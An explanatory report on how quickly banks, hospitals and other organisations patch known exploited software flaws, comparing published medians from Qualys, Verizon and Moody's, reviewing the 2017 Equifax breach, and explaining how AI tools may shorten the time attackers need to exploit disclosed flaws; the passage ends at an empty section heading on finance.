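# How fast regulated firms patch software and contain incidents, and what this means for AI-speed attacks

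## What happens between the discovery of a software flaw and its repair?

A software vulnerability is a defect in a program that an attacker can use to do something the system's owner did not permit, such as reading files or running commands. A patch is a change to the installed software that fixes the defect. The vendor usually writes the patch, but it protects an organisation only after the organisation installs it, which often takes months. The credit-rating firm Moody's, in *Risks posed by unpatched software flaws vary by industry and region* (2026), found that a typical organisation whose debt it rates took 87 days to clear half of the flaws that attackers were known to use.

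CISA, the US cyber agency, warned in *BOD 26-04* (2026), an order to other federal agencies, that attackers' use of AI may further narrow the time between the release of a patch and the exploitation of the flaw it fixes. Whether banks, hospitals and utilities can keep up depends on several intervals that people easily confuse, because each starts and ends at a different event in the life of a flaw.

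### From discovery to publication

Moody's, in *AI is uncovering software bugs faster than firms can patch them* (2026), attributes software flaws to programs with millions of lines of code, third-party components, default settings that favour convenience, and continued support for insecure old systems. Programmers also reuse code, so one mistake can appear in many products. Researchers find flaws by reading code or by "fuzzing", which means feeding a program large volumes of malformed input and watching for crashes. AI tools now help with both, and the more autonomous ones explore a codebase, guess where a flaw might be and write attack code to test the guess.

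What happens next depends on who finds the flaw. An attacker who finds it first can exploit it, and a flaw that attackers exploit before a patch exists is called a zero-day. A well-meaning researcher normally reports it privately. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates such reports, describes the usual sequence. The researcher tells the vendor or, if necessary, a third-party coordinator. The vendor checks that the report is accurate, ranks it against other reports, and develops and tests a fix. Then the parties publish an advisory. The organisations that run the software are generally not involved until they receive the advisory.

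Time to exploit runs from a flaw's disclosure, or from the release of its patch, to the first known use of the flaw in an attack. It is negative if the attack came first. Time to remediate is usually measured from disclosure too, and ends when an organisation has removed the flaw from its systems. The two measures are comparable only if they start from the same event, which is not always the case. Souppaya and Scarfone (2022), in *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, a handbook from the US standards institute NIST, note that a vendor may announce a flaw days, weeks or months before the patch is ready. Products that the vendor no longer supports never get a patch.

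Publishing a patch also helps attackers. The advisory names the product and the affected versions. The patch reveals more, because anyone can compare the program before and after the update and look for the defect in the parts that changed. An attacker who understands the change can write an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw) and try it on anyone who has not yet updated. Security researchers call a publicly known flaw with an available patch an n-day.

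AI tools can automate much of that comparison. Greig (2026) reports in *Google*, an article for the news site The Record, that Google's threat analysts think attackers may find it easier to use AI on patches, advisories and sample attack code than to hunt for new zero-days. The analysts were more confident that the rise in exploitation during 2026 came from fast, targeted use of high-risk flaws rather than a flood of zero-days. Vendors have no good way to avoid this problem, because a fix released to every customer also reaches attackers, and holding it back would leave customers open to anyone who had found the flaw independently.

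### CVE numbers, severity scores and the KEV catalogue

A published flaw normally receives a number in the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) register, which the non-profit MITRE Corporation runs and CISA sponsors. CISA explains in *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* that vendors, open-source projects, research groups and others can obtain authority to assign numbers within an agreed scope. They can reserve a number and publish the description later, so the reservation date does not reliably show when the flaw was disclosed.

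The CVE register gained about 48,000 entries in 2025. *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean?* (Jericho, 2026) compares that total with VulnDB, a separate database that covers every CVE and tracked 44,146 vulnerabilities over the same period. By that comparison, at least 4,000 of the year's entries did not represent distinct flaws. VulnDB also holds more than 116,000 vulnerabilities that have no CVE number. Google's analysts, as Greig reported, counted 5,045 disclosures in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. By mid-November, the year's CVE count had passed 100,000, more than double the 2025 total, according to *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026).

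No firm can treat so many flaws as equally urgent. Firms have traditionally ranked them with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a base score from 0 to 10. SingCERT's *Security Bulletin 10 June 2026* (2026), a weekly list from Singapore's computer emergency team, uses the customary bands: 9.0 and above is critical, 7.0 to 8.9 high, 4.0 to 6.9 medium and 0.1 to 3.9 low. The base score describes how bad the flaw would be if somebody used it, but not whether anybody does, or whether a given firm's copy of the software is on the open internet or on an isolated machine. Ranking by base score also leaves many flaws in the top band. The technology news site The Stack reported an analysis by Jerry Gamblin of Cisco in which 3,984 of the entries for 2025 were rated critical, more than 300 a month.

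CISA set up the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue in 2021 to give defenders a shorter list. It adds a flaw only if the flaw has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence that someone ran malicious code on a system without the owner's permission, and there is a clear action for the affected organisation to take, usually installing the vendor's update. Failed attacks count as exploitation, even those on a honeypot (a decoy machine meant to attract intruders), but scanning the internet for vulnerable machines and publishing proof-of-concept code do not.

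Very few flaws meet these conditions. Moody's put additions to the KEV catalogue at about 20 a month in 2025, compared with some 4,000 new CVEs, or roughly one addition for every 200 disclosures. The ratio is nearly the same for total entries, with about 1,500 in the KEV catalogue in February 2026 and more than 320,000 in the CVE register a month later. Google's analysts, who count differently, found even fewer exploited flaws, with 127 in 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026.

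Attackers exploit so few flaws because they need only one way in, and most flaws are not worth the effort. As Moody's explains, a single exploit for a product that thousands of organisations run can open thousands of networks, and Microsoft's products alone account for close to a quarter of the catalogue. Firewalls, gateways and remote-access systems also appear disproportionately often, because they face the internet and an attacker can often exploit them without logging in or tricking a user. A flaw in an obscure program deep inside a network offers neither as many targets nor such easy access.

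However, part of the pattern arises because researchers and governments watch the big vendors most closely and so are more likely to notice exploitation there. A flaw that attackers use quietly against a niche product may never reach the catalogue, so the one-in-200 ratio is better read as a minimum. The catalogue also lags by design, since a flaw is added only after an attack or an attempted one. A firm that measures its time to remediate from KEV listing therefore starts counting after attackers have begun trying to exploit the flaw.

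CISA now tells federal agencies to set repair deadlines based on whether the flaw is in the KEV catalog, whether the affected system is open to the public internet, whether an attacker could automate every step of the exploit, and whether success would give the attacker total or only partial control.

### Inside the firm

Once the advisory is out, the organisations that run the software take over the work. Souppaya and Scarfone divide this work into learning of the flaw, planning a response, carrying it out, verifying it and then monitoring it.

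It can be hard for a firm to tell whether an advisory concerns it, because it first has to know what software it runs, down to individual packages and libraries. Most firms rely at least partly on a scanner, a tool that checks machines for vulnerable versions. The detection date is the day the scanner first reports the flaw, and many published patching times count from that date rather than from disclosure. The scanner typically reports the flaw on several machines, and each machine counts as a separate instance. Some instances close within days and others stay open for years, so analysts often draw a survival curve, which plots the share still open after each number of days, instead of relying on one average.

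During planning, the firm chooses how to respond to the flaw. It can patch the software, accept the risk, shift part of the risk to an insurer or a cloud provider, or remove the software. It can also give itself more time to patch by using a compensating control, such as isolating the machine behind a firewall or switching off the vulnerable feature. According to Souppaya and Scarfone, only a patch, an update or an upgrade eliminates the vulnerability completely without removing functionality.

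If the firm decides to patch, it obtains the file, confirms that it is genuine, tests it, and schedules the installation. Most of the delay occurs during these steps. The firm may have to wait for a planned outage, update other programs that interact with the patched one, or finish more urgent patches first. Thorough testing gives attackers more time to exploit the flaw and may still miss a problem, but skipping it risks breaking a system that customers depend on.

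Installing a patch does not always end the exposure. Some patches take effect only after a restart, which is one reason for the verification step. Time to remediate is best measured until the firm verifies that the flaw is gone. The flaw can still return, for example when someone restores a machine from an old backup, so the handbook recommends that firms keep monitoring a patch after verifying it.

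### Regulated firms and AI-enabled software

In this report, a regulated firm is an organisation whose security is supervised under the rules of its sector. The main cases are banks, insurers, hospitals, medical-device makers and utilities. Regulation may set a deadline for patching, but it may also slow the firm down. Souppaya and Scarfone mention equipment in highly regulated sectors that only the manufacturer may patch, after extensive testing and certification. A customer who installs the update without the manufacturer can lose the warranty and future support.

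AI-enabled software is software that relies on a machine-learning model, such as a bank's customer-service assistant or a hospital program that flags suspicious scans. The term covers the model, the code that serves it, and any tools the model can call, such as a database search. A vendor can patch the serving code like any other software, but a weakness in the model's behaviour may have no faulty line of code to correct.

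### Patching and containment: Equifax, 2017

Patching closes a way in, while containment stops an intruder who is already inside from spreading or doing further harm. Containment is timed separately from patching. Dwell time runs from the intruder's entry to detection, and containment time runs from detection until the intrusion can no longer spread. A firm can be good at patching and bad at containment, or the reverse. The 2017 breach at Equifax, one of the three large US credit bureaus, involved failures at both.

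The flaw was in Apache Struts, a widely used open-source toolkit for building web applications, and it let an attacker run commands on the affected server. It became public on 7 March 2017, according to SecurityWeek, and the government alerted Equifax the next day. GAO's *Data Protection* (2018), a report by the US Congress's audit office, uses Equifax's documents and interviews with its staff to reconstruct what followed. On 10 March unidentified individuals scanned Equifax's systems for the flaw and found it on the portal where consumers dispute errors in their credit files. They got in and confirmed they could run commands, but took no data. Equifax had sent the government's notice to its administrators using an out-of-date mailing list, so the people responsible for installing the patch never received it. About a week after the flaw became public, the company scanned its own network,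 but the scan missed the portal.

Attackers began to extract data on 13 May, in what Equifax officials described as a separate incident. Through the portal they reached unencrypted usernames and passwords, which they used to move from the portal's 3 databases to 48 unrelated ones. They ran about 9,000 queries. A device meant to inspect the traffic was letting encrypted connections through unchecked because a digital certificate had expired about ten months before the breach. On 29 July an administrator replaced the certificate and saw signs of the intrusion. Equifax blocked several internet addresses that day and took the portal offline the next day, after seeing more suspicious activity. By then the attackers had reached the personal information of at least 145.5 million people.

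| Interval | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure to the attackers' scan of Equifax | 7 March | 10 March | 3 days |
| Time to remediate, from disclosure | 7 March | 30 July (portal offline) | 145 days |
| Time to remediate, from detection by Equifax's scanner | None: the scan missed the flaw | None | No figure |
| Dwell time of the data theft | 13 May | 29 July | About 76 days |
| Containment | 29 July | 30 July | 1 day |

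The third row matters for interpreting patching statistics. A measure that starts when the firm's own scanner reports a flaw would have left out the instance that the attackers exploited, making Equifax's average look better. In *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018), Republican staff of the House Oversight Committee called the breach "entirely preventable", and a patch in March would have closed the route that the attackers took in May. By the summer, a patch alone would not have been enough, because it would not have cancelled the passwords that the attackers had already found.

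Equifax was regulated throughout. Federal rules required it to maintain a security programme for customer information, and two agencies shared the oversight. But GAO explains that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforced those rules, could typically act only after an incident. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau could examine large credit bureaus in advance, but not for compliance with the security rules.

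## How long do organisations take to patch, and why do the published figures disagree?

Estimates of how long organisations take to patch a known exploited vulnerability range from 9 to 87 days. The estimates are compatible because they measure different things over roughly the same period. The 9-day figure is the time to fix one machine, the 43-day figure in Verizon's latest report is the time to fix every affected machine in an organisation, and the 87-day figure is how long a flaw stays visible from the internet. The analysts also treated flaws that were still unfixed differently, which alone can halve a median.

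### Scans from inside the network

Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the US telecoms company's latest annual Data Breach Investigations Report, draws on scans of more than 13,000 organisations, supplied by several makers of scanning software. Their scanners look at machines inside an organisation's network, so they can find a flaw on an employee's laptop as well as on a public web server.

Verizon looked only at KEVs, but it counted every KEV that the scanners found by the end of 2025, including flaws that CISA had listed years before. Organisations had patched every instance of only 26% of them, down from 38% a year earlier. They had patched no instance of another 16%, up from 12%. They had patched the remaining 58% on some machines but not others. Verizon acknowledges that organisations may have knowingly accepted the risk of some of these gaps.

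Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) gives the same figures for "critical vulnerabilities". It uses the phrase for anything in the KEV catalogue, whatever its CVSS score, so the figures do not describe the much larger set of flaws that score 9.0 or above.

When an organisation patched every instance of a KEV, it took a median of 43 days from detection. Verizon compares this with 32 days the year before. Tenable's commentary, *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), calls this a 34% increase. Tenable was one of the scanner companies that supplied the data.

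That comparison is doubtful. GreyNoise (2025), a security firm that monitors attack traffic, summarised the previous edition and reported 32 days as the median only for flaws in "edge" devices, such as firewalls and remote-access gateways. It gave the median for all KEVs as 38 days. SecurityWeek also gave 32 days as the figure for VPNs and internet-facing appliances. If they are right, the median time to full remediation rose by 5 days rather than 11. The fall in the share of KEVs that organisations fully remediated, from 38% to 26%, is unaffected because both percentages cover all KEVs.

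These figures show whether organisations finished patching, but not how fast the number of vulnerable machines fell. Verizon measured that using only Qualys records. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) describes the method in an appendix. The dataset has 1.01 billion records, each for one instance (one flaw on one machine), and Qualys followed every instance whether or not anybody fixed it. The table gives the share still open at intervals after CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalogue. Qualys counted instances already fixed by that date as closed on day 0.

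| Year to 31 October | Instances | Open at day 7 | Open at day 28 | Open at day 91 | Open at day 364 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 68.7 million | 61.5% | 44.6% | 32.4% | 18.0% |
| 2023 | 120.8 million | 70.7% | 34.8% | 19.4% | 7.3% |
| 2024 | 295.8 million | 60.0% | 27.0% | 14.6% | 5.1% |
| 2025 | 527.3 million | 68.1% | 35.0% | 20.6% | 9.0% |

Patching mostly improved until 2024 and then fell back to about its 2023 level. Because the total number of instances had grown so much, the 35% still open at day 28 in 2025 came to 184 million, compared with 31 million in 2022. The first row is the least reliable because the KEV catalogue was new that year and organisations were still learning to use it.

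Among the instances that organisations fixed, the median time from detection to closure was 9 days in both 2024 and 2025. Qualys also timed the same repairs from the date of KEV listing, and by that measure the median rose from 10 days to 13.

Some of the nearly eightfold growth in instances was certainly extra work for a typical organisation, but it is hard to tell how much. Across Verizon's wider sample, the median organisation had 16 different KEVs to patch in 2025, up from 11. Verizon also reports that the number of organisations in the Qualys data changed little from year to year, but Qualys attributes the growth partly to "broader organizational coverage". The instance count also rises when an existing customer scans more of its machines, and those machines may have been vulnerable all along.

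Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers incidents up to 31 October 2025, according to its web page. Qualys used the same reporting year, so neither dataset reflects the doubling of CVE disclosures in 2026.

### Scans from the internet

Moody's used external scans by its affiliate Bitsight, which searches the internet for signs of vulnerable software and works out which organisation each machine belongs to. Moody's matched the results to about 9,500 issuers, meaning the companies, financial institutions and public bodies whose debt it rates. Among flaws that Bitsight first detected during the previous two years, half of the KEVs no longer appeared in its scans after 87 days. The median was 59 days for KEVs that criminals had used in ransomware attacks and 107 days for flaws outside the KEV catalogue.

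A KEV listing may make organisations patch sooner, but KEVs are also more severe on average, and organisations patch severe flaws sooner anyway. Edwards (2024) separated the two effects in an earlier Bitsight study, *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog*. Nearly 60% of the KEVs that Bitsight tracked had a critical CVSS score, compared with 30% of other flaws. Organisations fixed critical KEVs 2.6 times as fast as other critical flaws, but they fixed medium-severity KEVs at almost the same speed as other medium-severity flaws.

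Bitsight observes organisations from the outside, and as of February 2026 it could detect only about 35% of KEVs. It cannot detect flaws on internal servers, and Edwards notes that it will almost never detect them in programs that run on employees' computers. It also avoids any test that would require breaking in.

Bitsight also cannot tell how a flaw went away. Moody's treats a flaw as closed if Bitsight has not observed it for 15 days after the last sighting. The organisation may have installed the patch, switched the machine off, or put it behind a firewall where Bitsight can no longer reach it. These have much the same effect on an attacker outside the network, but an unpatched machine behind the firewall is still vulnerable to an attacker who is already inside.

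The 87 days are also counted from Bitsight's first sighting of a flaw, rather than from its disclosure. Bitsight typically needs days or even weeks after disclosure to work out how to detect a flaw, so the median counted from disclosure would be longer. Poireault (2026) blurs this difference in the news article *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*, writing that half of the flaws remain open three months after disclosure.

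Poireault was covering a report that Moody's published in October 2026. The report repeats the medians of 87 and 107 days from April, using the same Bitsight data from February. Moody's warned that remediation times might have changed since then. Because the report reuses the February data, it cannot show whether patching sped up or slowed down over the summer.

The median of 87 days is also a poor guide to how often a given organisation has an unpatched vulnerability. In an average month of 2025, close to 40% of issuers had a KEV that had been visible for at least 45 days, and more than a quarter had one that had been visible for over a year. Among the tenth of issuers with the most internet-facing systems, 78% had a KEV at least 45 days old, compared with 7.2% of the tenth with the fewest. Issuers with more systems did not patch more slowly, but having more systems made it more likely that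 at least one was behind on patches.

### One flaw on ten servers

The inside figures of 9 and 43 days can describe the same organisation. In an invented example, a firm's scanner reports a KEV on ten servers on the same morning. The firm patches nine of them on day 9. The tenth runs an old application that the patch might break, so the firm tests for another month and patches that server on day 43.

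If a firm patches a flaw on nine servers in 9 days and on a tenth in 43, an analyst who counts instances of the flaw gets a median repair time of 9 days and a mean of 12.4. An analyst who counts whole organisations gets 43 days, because the firm still had the flaw until then. Both measurements are correct, but an attacker who reached the firm's network on day 30 could still have exploited the flaw on the tenth server.

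The figures also depend on the starting point. Suppose the vendor disclosed the flaw 6 days before the scanner reported it, and CISA added it to the KEV catalogue 10 days after the scanner's report. The firm then took 49 days from disclosure, 43 from detection and 33 from KEV listing. The nine quick repairs came a day before the listing, so they count as taking zero days when measured from it.

Bitsight might record a different repair time because it scans from outside the firm. If only the tenth server faces the internet, Bitsight can't see the nine prompt repairs. If it first notices the tenth server on day 14, it records a repair time of 29 days. If the firm blocks outside access to that server on day 20 while it tests the patch, the flaw disappears from Bitsight's scans after 6 days, although the firm's own scanner keeps reporting it until day 43.

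In this example the outside view makes the firm look faster, yet the outside median is the longest of the published figures. One reason is that Bitsight mostly sees servers and network appliances, which are awkward to patch because taking them offline interrupts a service. Scanners inside the network also detect browsers and the many desktop programs that can update themselves. Another likely reason is that every organisation in the Qualys data has bought a product for finding vulnerabilities, whereas Moody's includes issuers whether or not they scan their own machines.

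The remaining reason is that Moody's kept unfixed flaws in the calculation, and the inside medians leave them out.

| Median | Source | What the analysts timed | Clock starts | Flaws still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 days | Qualys | One flaw on one machine | First detection by an inside scanner | Left out |
| 13 days | Qualys | One flaw on one machine | KEV listing | Left out |
| 43 days | Verizon | One flaw on every affected machine in an organisation | First detection by an inside scanner | Left out |
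| 87 days | Moody's | A flaw visible on an issuer's internet-facing systems | First detection from outside | Included |

Any pooled median also hides wide differences between products. Qualys looked separately at 52 well-documented KEVs. The median time to close an instance was 232 days for a flaw in Cisco IOS XE, the operating software of many routers and switches, and 530 days for one in Apache ActiveMQ, which passes messages between business applications. Far fewer machines run these products than run Windows, so they barely affect a median across half a billion instances.

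The same imbalance may explain why Tenable's results look so much worse than Qualys'. Tenable grouped KEVs by product type and found that in nearly every group, organisations had left more than half of the affected machines unpatched. Development tools were worst, followed by the software that runs virtual machines. Qualys found only 9% of instances still open after a year. Reporting a figure for each product group gives neglected systems as much prominence as the desktops that update every month.

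### Flaws that nobody has fixed yet

A flaw that is still open has no repair time, so an analyst can leave it out of the average. Tenable's *What is the lifespan of a vulnerability*, an older study, excluded vulnerabilities that nobody had remediated on the grounds that they could skew the results. But excluding them also skews the results and makes organisations look faster than they are, because the flaws that stay open are disproportionately the slow ones.

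Suppose a scanner finds ten instances on the same day. The firm fixes seven of them, on days 2, 4, 6, 9, 20, 45 and 80. The other three are still open on day 100, when the data end.

| Day | Still open, of all ten | Still open, of the seven eventually fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 60% | 43% |
| 20 | 50% | 29% |
| 45 | 40% | 14% |
| 80 | 30% | 0% |
| **Median** | **20 days** | **9 days** |

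Leaving out the three unfixed instances cuts the median from 20 days to 9. It also makes every machine appear fixed by day 80, when three are still vulnerable. If the firm had fixed only four of the ten, the true median would not be known yet, because fewer than half would have been fixed, but the median of those four repairs would still look good.

Medical researchers faced this problem long before security analysts did. Some patients are still alive when a trial ends, so researchers know only that these patients survived at least that long. Statisticians call such observations censored. Survival analysis, which Edwards applies to software flaws, uses the time each censored case is known to have lasted.

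The table above is an easy case because the firm found all ten instances on the same day. In practice scanners find new ones all the time, so some have a year of history when the data end and others have a week. The standard solution, which Edwards used, is the Kaplan–Meier estimate. It breaks the period into steps, works out what share of open flaws survived each step, and multiplies the shares together:

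S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

S(t) is the estimated share of flaws still open after t days. For each step up to day t, n is the number of flaws open and under observation when the step began, and d is the number that organisations fixed during it.

Suppose the firm again has ten instances and fixes four in the first week, so 60% remain open. Two of the remaining six have only a week of history, so they are left out of the calculation for the second week. The firm fixes one of the other four that week, so 75% of those four remain open. The estimated share still open after two weeks is 0.6 × 0.75, or 45%. Counting the two instances with short histories as fixed would have given 30%, and counting them as open for the full two weeks would have given 50%.

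The method assumes that flaws which drop out of the data would have been fixed at the same rate as those that stayed. But Qualys excluded records that customers had marked as ignored, and customers might well ignore flaws they do not intend to fix. If many did, the true share of flaws still open is higher than the published curve shows.

Leaving out flaws that are still open makes patching look faster. In Qualys' data, organisations had closed 480.2 million of the 2025 instances and left 47.1 million open by the end of the observation period. At day 91, 20.6% of all instances were open, but the figure drops to 12.8% if the 47.1 million are excluded.

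The main body of the Qualys report gives 11.9% at 90 days, while the appendix gives 20.6%. Qualys attributes differences between the two to slightly different 12-month windows, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of almost nine percentage points. More likely, the curve in the main body leaves out the open instances, or perhaps covers a narrower set of flaws. The 20.6% is the better figure for how much is still exposed after three months.

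The same caution applies even more strongly to Verizon's 43 days. A KEV gets a date of full remediation only when the organisation has fixed every instance of it, and organisations had done that for 26% of the KEVs in the data. The 43 days therefore describe only that 26%. Some of the rest were recent discoveries that organisations went on to fix, but many had not yet been fully fixed.

A median can also come out too long if a scanner starts watching late. This is part of the reason Moody's 87 days shouldn't be compared with Edwards' earlier result. Using Bitsight scans from 2023, Edwards found a median of about 175 days for KEVs and 621 days for other flaws. Comparing the two studies directly would suggest that organisations had become twice as fast at patching KEVs and nearly six times as fast at patching everything else. Qualys' data from inside networks show no improvement that large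 over those years.

The two studies covered very different organisations. Edwards covered 1.4 million, of every size, while Moody's covered 9,500 substantial enough to have a credit rating. Edwards found that organisations with more employees patched faster, so the change of sample alone would probably shorten the median patching time. The studies also covered different flaws. At the time of the earlier study, Bitsight could detect 195 KEVs, about a fifth of the catalogue.

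Many of the flaws in the earlier study were also old. Edwards gives the example of CVE-2020-17144, a flaw in Microsoft's Exchange mail server. Bitsight did not begin to detect it until September 2023, long after patches became available. Its data therefore missed the organisations that had patched promptly and included only servers that had been left unpatched, and no instance it recorded met CISA's deadline. A sample with many such flaws will produce a long median however quickly organisations deal with new ones. Moody's used only flaws that Bitsight had first seen in the previous two years, which should have removed some, but not all, of this backlog.

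### Is there a limit to how fast people can patch?

Qualys draws the much bigger conclusion that manual patching has what it calls a human ceiling. In all four years of its records, between 58% and 64% of KEV instances were still open a week after detection, even though organisations had bought tools, refined their procedures and faced new government mandates in the meantime. Testing, approval and scheduled maintenance all take time, and in Qualys's view no amount of staff or urgency will let a manual process avoid those delays.

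Verizon more tentatively suggests that the data might be a first measurement of a "speed of light" for remediation, and hopes that other researchers will investigate. It advises organisations to choose carefully which KEV instances to fix, since they manage to fix only 30% to 40% of them in the first week.

In *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Abbasi (2026), who heads Qualys' threat research unit, argues without reservation that no incremental investment in staffing, tools or process can close the gap. Abbasi's solution is software that confirms which flaws an attacker could use and then fixes them without waiting for a person. Qualys sells a platform for this purpose, and Abbasi describes the data as the company's strongest case so far for changing the model. This commercial interest does not make the records wrong, but it is a reason to check whether they support Abbasi's conclusion, and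 they support only part of it.

Organisations may have worked as fast as ever in 2025 and fallen behind because the number of flaws outgrew their capacity, but the data don't establish this. Between 2023 and 2024 the number of instances rose by 145%, yet organisations did better at every milestone in the table, with the share open at day 28 falling from 34.8% to 27.0%. They did worse between 2024 and 2025, when the number rose by only 78%. Perhaps they were close to their limit in 2024 and the next increase pushed them over it, but the data would look much the same if something else had gone wrong in 2025.

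It is also unclear whether organisations worked as fast as ever, because the steady median of 9 days covers only the instances they fixed. Qualys points out that the average time from detection to closure improved from 32.0 days to 23.6. But that average can also fall when organisations leave more of the difficult cases open, since it counts only completed repairs. The closure rate did fall, from 96.4% to 91.1%.

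About two-thirds of the deterioration at day 7 was already present on the day of KEV listing. Qualys' counts imply that 80.4% of instances were still open that day in 2024 and 85.8% in 2025. Organisations patched more instances before listing in 2025 than in 2024, 63.7 million compared with about 49 million, but this was a smaller share of a larger total. Patching was also somewhat slower in the first week after listing. Of the instances open on the day of listing, roughly 75% were still open a week later in 2024, and 79% in 2025.

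The ceiling may be stable because it reflects organisations' targets rather than how fast they can patch. Moody's notes that CISA has recommended fixing most KEVs within 21 days. A firm that plans around that target will leave many machines unpatched after one week, even if it could have finished sooner. This would keep the figure flat from year to year, and a shorter target might change it.

The number of instances is also a poor measure of human effort. An administrator may close ten thousand instances in an afternoon by approving one Windows update, but need a month of meetings to patch a single server that runs a fragile application. So 527 million instances may have required far fewer manual tasks, and an eightfold increase does not mean that patching teams had eight times as much work.

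Qualys has stronger evidence about the long tail of unpatched flaws. In the 2025 data, the share of instances still open fell only from 9.7% to 9.0% between day 280 and day 364. Qualys concludes that organisations have in effect stopped working on these flaws, and suggests plausible reasons: nobody knows who owns the machine, the software is too old to update, or the business will not allow the downtime. The data probably make the tail look somewhat flatter than it is, because CISA added some of the flaws late in the reporting year. Qualys could not have tracked those for 364 days, and not all of the 47 million open instances are a year old. Even so, the tail was flatter than in any of the three previous years.

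Automated patching would not obviously help with this group. Software cannot patch a product that the vendor has abandoned, and an organisation that is afraid to restart a machine will be no more willing to let software restart it. For such machines, Qualys proposes compensating controls, which software can also apply automatically.

Automation can help more in the first few weeks, when much of the delay comes from waiting for approval or the next maintenance window. The four-year curve doesn't show how much more, because it pools organisations that patch automatically with those that patch by hand. A fair test would compare what share of instances each group had closed after a week, for the same flaw on the same kind of machine. If the automated group also stalled at 40%, human delays would explain little of the shortfall.

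## Do banks, hospitals and other regulated organisations patch faster?

Banks fix KEVs about two and a half weeks faster than the typical organisation in the latest data. Hospitals were close to average in 2023. Utilities leave few old KEVs visible from the internet, but so do real estate firms, which mostly have no comparable security supervisor. Telecoms companies do badly even though many governments regulate their security. Regulation may make organisations patch faster, but differences between sectors can't prove it, because regulated firms also differ from others in their budgets, technology and networks.

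### Speed and exposure

Moody's *Arms Race* (2026), a report on banks and AI, gives the median time to fix a known exploited vulnerability (KEV) as 69 days for banks and 87 days for all sectors. The all-sector figure includes banks, so the gap between banks and everyone else is probably slightly more than 18 days.

The other measure is exposure, the share of issuers with a KEV at least 45 days old. Moody's chose that threshold because attackers took an average of 44 days to start exploiting a new flaw in 2025, according to the security firm Flashpoint. The table shows the two measures for the sectors where Moody's describes both.

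| Sector | Issuers with a KEV at least 45 days old, average month of 2025 | Speed of repair |
|---|---|---|
| All issuers | Close to 40% | Median of 87 days |
| Banks | Under a third | Median of 69 days |
| Education | Over 60% | Slower than average |
| Telecommunications | Over 60% | Slower than average |
| IT software | High | One of the shortest medians |

Media companies and technology hardware makers also exceeded 60%. As with banks, the figure was under a third for utilities, oil and gas companies, real estate firms, and regional and local governments in advanced economies.

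The number of machines can explain why software companies patch fast but are still highly exposed. Suppose a software company has 100 machines on the internet, each with a 1% chance of carrying an old KEV in a given month. If the machines are independent, the company has a 63% chance of having at least one. A firm with only five machines has a 10% chance, even if it patches half as well and each machine's chance is 2%. Real machines aren't independent, since one team often patches many of them, but the number of machines still matters a great deal.

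The 45-day measure also counts an issuer only once, however many flaws it has. Among issuers with at least one KEV in 2025, the median had 10 instances and a quarter had more than 34. Speed is therefore the better measure of how well an organisation patches, though exposure better predicts whether an attacker will find a way in.

### Do big companies patch worse?

In Moody's data, high revenue did not slow repairs any more than a large network did. Among non-financial companies, the number of internet-facing systems predicted exposure better than revenue did. A company with high revenue may have few such systems to patch.

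An older study by SecurityScorecard, which rates organisations' security from outside, seems to contradict this. Across 1.6 million organisations, those with 10 or fewer open flaws took about a month to close half of them, while those with hundreds took a year. But SecurityScorecard grouped organisations by number of open flaws, whereas Moody's grouped them by systems and revenue. Open flaws pile up at any organisation that patches slowly, so slow patching may have caused the long backlogs, rather than the other way round.

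A survey published in October 2026 also appears to show that big companies do worse. At companies with revenue of $1 billion or more, 66% of security leaders admitted knowingly leaving high-severity or critical flaws unpatched "at least sometimes", compared with 27% at companies with revenue under $250 million (Poireault, 2026, *$1bn Companies Twice as Likely to Leave Critical Flaws Unpatched*). Chainguard, a software supply chain security firm, commissioned the survey of 1,300 leaders in ten countries.

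The survey did not measure how many flaws these companies left open, or for how long. A company with thousands of flaws to fix each year will probably postpone at least one, even if it fixes nearly all of them promptly. Companies can only knowingly leave a flaw unpatched if they have found it, so a company with better scanners may have more unpatched flaws to report.

The answers about obstacles are more useful. Larger companies mainly cited disruption to operations (48%) and revenue-generating work that took priority (46%). Smaller companies mainly lacked capacity, and 59% of them had difficulty testing patches. Even the smaller companies had at least 500 employees, or 250 in three of the countries, so a small credit union or rural clinic would not have qualified.

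SecurityBrief UK's *KYND* (2026) describes another study, by the cyber risk analytics company KYND, of more than 2,000 mostly large organisations, including members of the FTSE 350 and S&P 500 share indices. KYND found that 11% were exposed to flaws that attackers were already using, and 88% of this group stayed exposed for six months or more. The 11% is so far below Moody's 40% that the two companies can hardly have counted the same flaws.

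The 88% figure may also make a typical flaw seem to stay open longer than it does. If KYND checked each organisation at a single moment, a flaw that lasts a year was twelve times as likely to be open then as one that lasts a month. Long-lasting flaws would therefore make up most of the results even if most flaws were short-lived.

Many smaller companies have had the advantage of not being worth a skilled attacker's time. Poireault reports that Moody's analysts expect this to change as AI makes attacks cheaper.

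### Regional differences

Exposure differs by location even among organisations with similar networks. Among the fifth of issuers with the most internet-facing systems, Moody's found higher exposure in Japan than in North America, the UK or Europe, and the lowest exposure in Australia.

Across the advanced economies, financial institutions were less exposed than other companies. The gap was especially large in Japan, where 85% of non-financial companies had an old KEV in an average month, compared with 41% of financial institutions. Moody's thinks non-financial companies have been slower to replace old systems, while financial institutions face more formal security expectations.

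In Japan, 41% of financial institutions had an old KEV, compared with about a third in North America, the UK and the advanced European economies. The gap between Japanese financial institutions and other Japanese companies is so large mainly because the other companies do badly, which makes it less of a success for financial regulation than it appears.

Exposure was lowest in Australia and New Zealand, both for financial institutions and for other companies. Moody's credits Australia's prescriptive oversight of finance and its national cyber security centre, which shares information and coordinates incident response. Financial oversight can't directly explain why Australian companies outside finance also have low exposure, but national coordination, newer technology or smaller networks might.

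### A closer look at finance

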